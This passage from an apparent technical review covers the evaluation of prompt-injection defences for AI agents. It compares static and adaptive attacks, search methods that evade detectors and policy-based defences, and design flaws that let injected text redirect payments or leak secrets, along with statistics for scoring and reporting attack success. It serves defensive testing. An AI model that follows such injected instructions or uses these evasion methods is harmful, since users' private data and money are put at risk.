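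A detector also did well against these attacks. When Rahman and Kim told GPT-4o-mini to look for any instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. The attacks still contain instructions, however well disguised, so a detector told what to look for can find them, but a false claim about a refund may contain no instruction to find.

The results come from an agent that takes a single step, and GPT-4o is now an old model. In the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials with similar pages leaked the secret, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or the product's own instructions explained the difference.

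### Where injection becomes false information

In one of their PIArena tests, Geng and colleagues used an injection that contained no instruction. The user asks a factual question, the model answers from retrieved passages, and the attacker plants false information that supports a wrong answer. The table compares this attack with an ordinary injection, their "combined" attack, on the same questions.

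| Defence | ASR, ordinary injection | R | ASR, false information | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | | 81% | |
| PISanitizer | 5% | 0.93 | 67% | 0.17 |
| SecAlign++ | 5% | 0.93 | 58% | 0.28 |
| DataFilter | 33% | 0.51 | 78% | 0.04 |
| PromptArmor | 62% | 0.09 | 82% | −0.01 |
| DataSentinel | 23% | 0.66 | 44% | 0.46 |
| PromptGuard | 21% | 0.69 | 74% | 0.09 |
| PIGuard | 23% | 0.66 | 81% | 0.00 |
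| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1.00 | 1% | 0.99 |

Most of the defences, including the two that had stopped nearly all the ordinary injections, barely helped against false information. Attention Tracker's score is meaningless because it rejects nearly everything. Geng and colleagues argue that when the attacker's goal is this close to the user's, an injection becomes plain disinformation, and neither the model nor the defence can check whether it is true.

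DataSentinel's partial success is harder to explain. It plants an instruction and checks whether the model still follows it after reading the outside text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that a false claim with no instruction in it should therefore never trigger the detector. But DataSentinel cut the ASR from 81% to 44%. False alarms may account for some of this, since DataSentinel also reduced the share of questions answered correctly when there was no attack, from 91% to 80%.

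By Amazon's definition, most of these attacks are probably not injections. The user asked a question without naming a source that settles it, so the attacks don't meet the definition's second condition. Counting the result against a detector designed only to find instructions would be unfair, although the distinction will matter little to a company whose assistant gives customers false answers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies directly, because a model with no independent evidence can't distinguish a false passage from a true one that looks the same.

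False claims don't always change a model's output, even without a defence. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 experiment in which Thornton planted comments claiming that some code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, which could judge the code directly.

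## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static attacks, which are written without the defence in mind. These rates can be very misleading, as Google found in 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test using 1,799 prompts containing injections that Google's researchers had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. When the researchers then searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one in one scenario worked in 94.6% of test conversations.

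The 18% correctly describes how Gemini 2.5 handles attacks made for an older model. But a company choosing a defence needs to know how it will do against someone who attacks it directly. Let ASR(x, D) be the success rate of an injection x against an agent with defence D. A static test measures this rate for an x chosen in advance, while the company wants to know

V(D) = max_x ASR(x, D)

which is the success rate of the best injection that anyone could write. Nobody can try every x, so even a good search only gives a lower bound on V(D). A high rate proves that the defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the tester searched badly.

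### What an adaptive test has to specify

A tester has to state what the attacker knows and can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only its outputs. Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

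The tester should also state the search method and the budget. Nearly all searches use the same loop: propose an injection, score the agent's response, keep the promising candidates and revise them. The budget is usually the number of times the attacker may query the defended agent. The tester should also inspect the successful attacks, because a search can exploit flaws in its own scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

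Finally, the tester has to check that the attack really adapted to the defence. Google's researchers tried three search methods on each of eight defences, first searching with the defence off and then with it on. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the search with the defence on did at least as well. In the other eight it did worse, missing attacks that the researchers had already found with the defence off. They suspect that some defences give the search a noisy signal without stopping the best attacks. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

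### How Google trained Gemini against its own attacks

In Google's tests, the attacker tried to make the assistant send out a secret from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker didn't know the secret or the rest of the conversation, so a single injection had to work across many conversations. In every scenario, at least one search method found an injection that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

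To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated varied conversations and used their search methods to produce thousands of successful injections. They also needed examples of good behaviour. For these they ran the model with a warning about private information placed after the outside text, and kept the answers that ignored the injection and did the user's task. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. They then ran fresh searches against the new model:

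| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (one model proposes injections, another prunes them) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (one model proposes, another suggests improvements) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens that raise the chance of success) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

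The attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but an attacker would use the most effective method. With TAP, R was 0.46 for email and only 0.05 for the calendar. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers think made the natural-language attacks more effective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

Google responded by adding further layers of defence. With the warning in place, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 with the warning did best, but most of the protection evidently came from the warning. The warning also tells the model not to reveal private information, which is a drawback because a user may want the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers say the warning probably works better in their simple tests, where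 the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than it would against longer attacks. They recommend combining trained models with systems such as CaMeL.

Later defences are trained on a wider range of attacks. Yang and colleagues, who designed CoDeL, argue that attackers usually break trained defences by delivering an old attack goal less conspicuously, rather than by choosing a new goal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that rewards its simulated attacker for variety and trains the model to check whether each instruction is relevant to the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. This is a much better result than Gemini 2.5's, but the defence's own designers reported it and all six attacks were black-box, so an outside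 team might find a stronger attack.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce content that its developer prohibits. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, but these two results are weak evidence about indirect injection.

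The researchers used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose tokens. They tried these only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the results of its own attempts. They used this on both jailbreak defences and on two injection defences tested without tools, StruQ and DataSentinel.
- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another scores them from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per case.
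- Human red-teaming was a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

StruQ failed in every case tested. DataSentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, but the trained attacker evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

They tested the other eight injection defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table shows results for seven of these defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The static attack comes from AgentDojo.

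| Defence | ASR, static attack | R | ASR, evolutionary search | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | 100% | |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 0.30 | 95% | 0.05 |
| ProtectAI detector | 15% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.10 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 0.13 | 94% | 0.06 |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 0.07 | 90% | 0.10 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 1.00 | 71% | 0.29 |
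| MELON | 0% | 1.00 | 89% | 0.11 |

(For the ProtectAI detector, the rates leave out cases in which it removed the secret that the attacker wanted, so its R is approximate.)

The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is itself a model. Nasr and colleagues measured an ASR of 5% with the static attack, compared with 35% for the Llama model it came from, which gives an R of 0.86, close to its developers' 0.87. The evolutionary search raised the ASR to 96% for Meta SecAlign and 100% for the Llama model, so R fell to 0.04. R had stayed nearly the same in another team's static test, but that did not predict how it would change under a different attack.

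GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a static test couldn't have compared the defences. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-level defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. This fits their results for Gemini and Llama, but spotlighting seems to have helped on GPT-5 Mini. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

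People did better than the search. Of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while each was beaten by at least one participant. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Participants weren't told which defence was running, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

Counting a scenario as broken after a single success hides differences between defences. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, an R of 0.96. With PromptGuard, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Neither figure is precise, because each defence had only one such scenario and participants differed in skill and effort, as they did in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. MELON probably made attacks take more work, but it didn't prevent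 them.

### Cheaper searches

A team without these resources can still run an adaptive test. The one in PIArena, by Geng and colleagues, uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the attacker. It first rewrites the injection in ten styles and tries several versions of each. If none works, it takes one version from each style and revises it. The attacker makes the text subtler if the defence flagged or removed it, and more forceful if the target model ignored it. If the reason for the failure is unclear, the attacker uses the response to guide the revision. The test stops at the first success or after a set number of rounds.

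These are averages over PIArena's 13 collections of questions, summaries and coding exercises. The static column gives the range over the two fixed attacks.

| Defence | ASR, static attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56–72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 4–11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 4–7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 22–37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 50–58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 12–26% | 45% |
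| PromptGuard | 25–30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 22–27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer had looked like the best compromise between security and utility, but its R under the adaptive attack was only 0.13. Attention Tracker's score again comes from rejecting nearly everything. Part of each increase comes from making many attempts, since a case counts as a success if any version works.

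SecAlign++ did much better than most, but its 21% attack success rate is not an upper limit. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which uses the same recipe, and Peng and colleagues' trained attacker did almost as well against their own version. The tests used different tasks and base models, but also different attackers. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, to write the injections. Success rates for adaptive attacks are comparable only if the attackers were about equally strong.

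*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker less information. The attacker isn't told which defence is running or what the user will ask, only how many times an injection succeeded. Over just six rounds, a language model uses the scores so far to guess the kind of defence and write a new injection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, this raised the ASR on AgentDojo from 0% to 28.0% for PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter. The undefended rate was 52.4%, so R was 0.47 for PIGuard and 0.36 for DataFilter.

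The attack worked best when the user's request left the most for the agent to decide. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the request specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as working through a to-do list. On such tasks an injection can look like another item on the list, so the attacker doesn't need to make it sound like a command. A company that mostly gives its agent precise requests could therefore see a much smaller share of attacks get through than one that mostly gives open-ended ones.

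### Whether policy enforcement is a harder target

To get past a detector, an attacker only has to find wording that it misses. With policy enforcement, the attacker also has to find a harmful action that the policy allows, or corrupt the policy itself.

Nasr and colleagues' results don't show whether this makes policies harder to beat. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because these set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so the attack would inevitably fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the plan depends on outside text.

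In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their adaptive attack targeted the language model that updates the policy, which Xiang and colleagues had criticised. It presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the policy. The evaluation used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran every condition three times.

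| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent's developers had reported similar rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. In the new test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

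The adaptive attack may have failed because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not run the attack without Progent, which would have checked this, so its R is unknown. They used one weak model both as the agent and to write the policies, and they tested one hand-written attack template without searching for a stronger one. The small variation between runs shows only that the result is repeatable in this setup. They describe the result as consistent with policy enforcement being a harder target, and it does not support a stronger conclusion.

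Ma and colleagues provide better evidence, because their attacker searched against the defended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 52.4% with no defence, 7.7% with Progent (R = 0.85) and 6.4% with DRIFT (R = 0.88). Both defences kept the ASR at or below 11% even on the loosely specified tasks where detectors did worst. On many of those tasks, they allowed only tools that read information, so no wording could have made the agent send money. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced utility by at most seven percentage points, although AgentDojo has few tasks of the kind on which Progent did badly in AgentDyn.

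Policy enforcement therefore seems harder to beat, at least for an attacker with six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. Neither study tested an attacker who knows the policy and searches at length for ways to do harm using only the actions it permits.

### Attacks on the design of a defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for flaws in its logic as well as better wording for the attack. Ji and colleagues read the logs of successful attacks on nine defences and traced them to six causes. Some defences controlled too loosely which tools the agent could choose or which values it could give them. Others let outside text reach the planner or relied on a checking model that made mistakes. The other two causes were gaps in the defences' policies and poor generalisation by trained models.

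An attacker can still divert a payment when a defence controls which tool an agent uses but not the tool's inputs. In one case, a user asked an agent protected by Progent to pay a bill. The language model that wrote the policy correctly allowed the payment tool but didn't restrict the recipient, so text in the bill could redirect the money. In another, a user asked an agent running IsolateGPT to refund a friend. The plan allowed the agent to read recent transactions and then make a payment, and an injection in the transactions supplied a different payee.

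Ji and colleagues designed three attacks around these flaws. The first rewrites the attacker's goal so that it uses tools the user's task already needs. It raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95% to 1.90% against CaMeL and from 0.84% to 3.37% against LlamaFirewall. The second gives different instructions to the agent and to the model that checks it. It raised the ASR from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's request, and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON. The third uses the agent's stored history to carry an injection to the planner, and was tested in a single demonstration against IsolateGPT.

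The paper stresses that attack success rates rose by a factor of up to 4.8, but none exceeded 6% in its large-scale tests. For CaMeL, the doubling amounts to about nine extra successes in 949 cases. Some of the increase may also come from a change in scoring. A language model judged the rewritten attacks, whereas the rates for the original attacks match those from the main benchmark, which checks the state of the simulated applications.

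Two adaptive attacks on MELON again show how much the attacker's effort matters. Ji and colleagues used a hand-written template, with GPT-4o as the agent, and succeeded in 4.53% of cases. Nasr and colleagues used a search and succeeded in 71% to 95%, depending on the model. The design flaws are real, but a few hand-written attacks can't show how much damage a determined attacker could do by exploiting them.

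### How much effort a real attacker can make

Ji and colleagues defend using fixed templates in most tests. They argue that templates are the most practical attack because attackers of deployed systems usually have little computing power and know little about their target. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume the opposite. Their search against detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt and could fit a separate injection to every case. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees neither the score nor the assistant's reasoning, and doesn't know what the user will ask. An ASR of 90% from such a search therefore doesn't predict how often real attacks will succeed.

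But real attackers can retry, so the objection doesn't justify relying on static tests. An attacker can often open an account with the same product, test injections there, and send one that works to many people. In Google's tests, creating an injection that was highly successful across unseen conversations cost less than $10. Ma and colleagues' attacker had very little information and needed only six rounds. It does have to see when an attack succeeds, but a thief could do that by checking whether payments arrive.

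A defence that can be broken can also be useful if it increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude the cases where the search never succeeded. The extra attempts help only if someone notices them, for example because the vendor limits how often an account can retry or investigates repeated alarms. They don't help against an attacker who first tests injections on a private copy of the same open model and detector.

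A short black-box search, run with the defence on and off, is a reasonable minimum for a team testing its own email assistant. Six rounds were enough to expose weaknesses in PIGuard, which had a perfect score against the static attack. If the assistant can make payments or send out confidential files, the team should also pay skilled people to attack it, after telling them exactly how the defence works.

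## Scoring the runs and reporting the uncertainty

After running the attacks, the team calculates an attack success rate (ASR) from the transcripts. Two careful teams could publish very different rates for the same model, depending on what they divide by, how many tries they give each attack, who decides whether an attack succeeded, and how they count runs that crashed.

### Four rates for one model

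The results that Dziemian and colleagues report from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, give at least four rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Rate | Share of what | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 12,000 attempts by participants | How often one try worked and stayed hidden |
| 1–3% | The same attempts, ignoring concealment | How often Opus took the harmful action |
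| 2.5% | 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one of the 13 models | How often an attack known to work somewhere also works on Opus |
| 35.1% | 37 scenarios, of which 13 fell at least once | In how many situations a crowd finds a working attack |

The 0.5% is useful for comparing Opus with other models attacked by the same participants. It is low partly because participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

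The 2.5% success rate includes the 44 attacks that people had found on Opus itself. At least half of those worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes. Without those 44 attacks, the rate would be at most about 1.7%.

The 35.1% rate matters most to a company that expects persistent attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the "at least one" result among its key findings from the competition. But this rate can only rise as people keep trying, and it is imprecise because there were only 37 scenarios. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 51%.

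In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mixing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be correct, but comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better.

The choice of denominator can also change which defence looks better. In Amazon's benchmark from *Beyond Instruction Override*, each of the 90 cases has several attacks. The next table counts successful runs, then cases in which at least one single-type attack worked. The case counts are averages over five models.

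| Defence | ASR per run | R | Cases broken, of 90 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | | 51.4 | |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 0.39 | 33.6 | 0.35 |
| DRIFT, removal only | 6.6% | 0.61 | 31.6 | 0.39 |

DRIFT is clearly better per run, but the two are nearly equal per case. The per-case difference is small because DRIFT often stops most of the attacks on a case but lets one through, which is enough for an attacker who can send several versions.

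### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000. A defence with a low per-attempt failure rate can therefore still be almost certain to fail against a persistent attacker.

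Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Opus faced about 324 attempts per scenario in the Arena. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but the successes also seem to have been concentrated in scenarios where Opus was weak.

The same thing happened in a different test of Opus 4.5, which used stronger attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates:

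| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates because it replaces each scenario's chance of failure with the average. Suppose one agent always fails in 10% of scenarios and never in the others, while another has a 10% chance of failing in every scenario. With one attempt per scenario, both have an expected ASR of 10%, so one round of testing isn't enough to distinguish them. With 50 attempts per scenario, the first agent still fails in only 10% of scenarios, but the second fails at least once in over 99%.

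Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect with jailbreaks. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, left the average one-try success rate mostly flat but spread the success rates of individual prompts much more widely. Those individual rates determine how much an attacker gains by retrying.

The formula also overestimates the rate if the attempts share one idea, since they will tend to fail together, or if the vendor blocks an account after a few alarms. It underestimates the rate if the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises between attempts. A team that wants the rate at 100 attempts should measure it instead of relying on the formula.

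Retries also shrink the relative reduction R, even when the defence works equally well each time. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's chance of success from 5% to 1% per attempt, so R = 0.8. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4% without the defence and 63.4% with it, so R falls to 0.36. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which gives an R of 0.27. Reports of R should therefore always include the number of attempts.

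### When no attack succeeds

Suppose none of n independent attacks works. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

AgentDojo has 629 attacked cases, so a defence that blocks every attack could still have a true ASR of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the true ASR is 2.3%.

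The bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested. PIGuard and MELON stopped the static attack in all 80 of Nasr and colleagues' cases, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate, but a search then reached success rates of 71% and 89%. Willison (2026) likewise says that 6,000 failed attempts against one system guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

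### Attacks that count for less than their number

AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 97 user tasks, and a tester usually runs them all with one attack wording. If the agent resists an injection while paying one particular bill, it will probably resist a similar injection during the same task. A common correction estimates how many independent cases the data are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 97 groups, m is about 6.5. If ρ were 0.3, the 629 cases would be worth about 237 independent ones, and a perfect score would allow a true rate of 1.3%. If ρ were 1, the bound would be 3.1%. (A clean score gives no data from which to estimate ρ, so the tester has to assume a value or take it from the undefended runs.)

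A shared template can matter even more, because if a model has learned to spot one wording, hundreds of cases with that wording are close to a single test. The Arena's collection of successful attacks has this problem on a smaller scale, since 63 of its 2,679 attacks are slight variations on one participant's template.

The Amazon researchers resampled whole cases, so they didn't have to assume a correlation. They drew 90 cases at random from their 90, allowing repeats, and kept every attack belonging to each case drawn. They recalculated the ASR for each of 10,000 such draws and took the middle 95% of the results. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 1,221 of 7,165 runs, or 17.0%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of 16.2% to 17.9%, but resampling the cases gave 13.3% to 21.1%, about as wide as the interval from 360 independent runs would be.

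*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for grouping in the data, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations.

Grouping can also make a comparison more precise. Spotlighting lowered the ASR in Amazon's benchmark from 17.0% to 15.6%, and the intervals for those two rates overlap almost completely. But a case that is easy to attack without spotlighting tends to be easy to attack with it too, so much of the variation cancels when both conditions use the same cases. The interval for the difference was a reduction of 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, so the benefit is small but probably real. A team comparing a defended and an undefended assistant should therefore run the same cases on both and report an interval for the difference.

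### Running the same attack twice

The same attack on the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. In their transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues reran each successful attack once on the model where it had originally worked. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families, and the proportion was similar for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but many attacks failed. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that one run per attack can be unreliable and would prefer several.

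Scores also vary when a whole evaluation is repeated. *evalci* notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *INFUSE* warns that a commercial provider's model may give different outputs even at temperature 0.

Extra runs are not always the best use of a budget. If n cases each get r runs, the variance of the average ASR is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/r) / n

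where σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both. For a fixed total of 100 runs, 100 cases run once will usually give a more precise average than 20 cases run five times. A team still needs to repeat some cases to find out how noisy its assistant is.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

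A bad scoring rule can distort results more than all this noise. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and scored the answers in several ways. The ASR was 96.0% under a keyword check that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model judge that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

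Agent tests have to deal with subtler errors. Most of the *INFUSE* results rely on one judge, GPT-4o-mini. To check it, three people labelled 219 transcripts without seeing its verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge agreed with the humans on about 82% of transcripts. Most attacks had failed, so chance alone would give about 62% agreement, and κ was only 0.53. The humans agreed with one another at κ = 0.85. A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with the humans at κ = 0.92.

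The single judge missed 24 of the 60 transcripts in which people saw the agent comply. It also reported an attack in 13 of the 151 where they saw none. The sample deliberately included many transcripts on which the three models disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than in the benchmark as a whole. On a second reading of 388 transcripts, the judge gave the same verdict only 90.2% of the time.

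Such errors don't simply cancel when a tester compares a defended agent with an undefended one. Let a be the true ASR, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured rate is

sa + f(1 − a)

If the judge only misses successes (f = 0), both measured rates shrink by the same factor and R stays correct. False alarms are worse for R, because they keep the measured rate with the defence from falling below f. If a defence cuts the true ASR from 40% to 8%, the true R is 0.8. With the judge's error rates from the human study (s = 0.60, f = 0.086), the measured rates would be 29% and 13%, and the measured R would be 0.56.

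Nguyen and colleagues warn that false alarms also build up over repeated attempts. A judge that mislabels 1% of failed attacks as successes has a 63% chance of mislabelling at least one in 100 failed attacks, if its errors are independent. A tester who counts an attack as successful after one reported success should have a person check that result.

Asking the judge a narrower question helps. In Amazon's benchmark, a program reads exact values such as a refund amount. When the harm is in free text, the program extracts that field, and a language model answers one yes-or-no question about it three times. The majority answer decides the score. Human labels matched 173 of 178 automatic scores (97.2%).

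Programmatic checks also make mistakes. *INFUSE* uses one alongside its judge to look for traces such as an altered credential file. Among the 40,625 runs with both scores, the judge and the check both reported a success in 12.8%, and at least one of them did in 23.6%. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements. In those where only the judge reported a success, the agent had typically begun to follow the injection but not finished. In those where only the check did, the agent had typically done something innocent that resembled the attack. The judge's rate is therefore closer to how often an injection influences the agent, and the check's rate is closer to how often it leaves damage.

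### Failures that look like security

The judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest ASR of the 19 models in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%. The programmatic check gave it 11.4%, higher than several other models. The researchers say the 3.2% should not count as robustness, because a spending limit of $1 to $3 per task cut runs short, and an expensive model gets fewer steps for that money. Sonnet completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, as one would expect if the budget often ran out. The limit doesn't explain why the two scoring methods disagree about the same runs, so Sonnet's real vulnerability remains unclear.

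In *INFUSE*, 972 of the 41,824 attacked runs recorded no call to a model. If a tester leaves such runs in the denominator, each one counts as a failed attack. Suppose 5 of 100 runs end in a successful attack and 20 crash. The ASR is 5% if the crashes count as failed attacks and 6.25% if the tester excludes them, but it would have been 25% if the attack had succeeded in every run that crashed. The tester should rerun the crashes where possible and report how many remain with the defence and how many without it, since the defence may be causing them.

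A refusal isn't always a sign of security either, because an attacker who only wants to stop the user's work succeeds if the agent abandons it. In an earlier set of 37,836 *INFUSE* runs, the judge found 100 refusals, and in 98 of them the agent did not complete the user's task. Some agents had recognised the injection but also dropped the user's task. Others had believed a planted message that the work was blocked.

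Benign utility shows whether an agent can do its job, and utility under attack shows whether it still can when there is an injection. An agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attack. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked *INFUSE* runs, although the judge reported a successful attack in 26.3%. It often carried out the injection as one more step in the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower ASR, 8.4%, but completed only 52.6% of the tasks.

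The most informative figure is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. The published rates imply that this share is between 68.0% and 73.7% for GPT-5 and between 44.2% and 52.6% for Haiku. GPT-5 isn't the safer choice on this evidence, since a stolen password can do far more harm than an unfinished task. But a table with only the ASR wouldn't show how often Haiku failed to complete the user's task.

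### A worked report

The table below gives the results for one defence from Amazon's benchmark in a form another team could check. The brackets show 95% intervals from resampling the cases.

| Item | No defence | DRIFT, removal only |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, at temperature 0 | The same models, which also run the defence |
| Harness | A loop that alternates reasoning and tool calls | The same loop, with suspected injections removed from tool results |
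| Environment | Simulated office, software project and marketplace, 90 cases | Same |
| Attacks | 1,343 single-type and 90 combined, all static | Same |
| Budget | One run per attack and model | Same |
| Scoring | Program, plus a model judge for free text; 97.2% agreement with people in a sample | Same |
| ASR | 1,221 of 7,165 runs, 17.0% [13.3–21.1] | 473 of 7,165 runs, 6.6% [4.8–8.5] |
| Change in ASR | | −10.4 points [−13.3 to −7.8], R = 0.61 |
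| Cases broken by a single-type attack | 51.4 of 90 | 31.6 of 90, R = 0.39 |
| Benign utility | 95.3% [93.3–97.1] | 98.0% [96.7–99.1] |
| Utility under attack | 83.7% [79.8–87.3] | 93.3% [91.4–95.0] |

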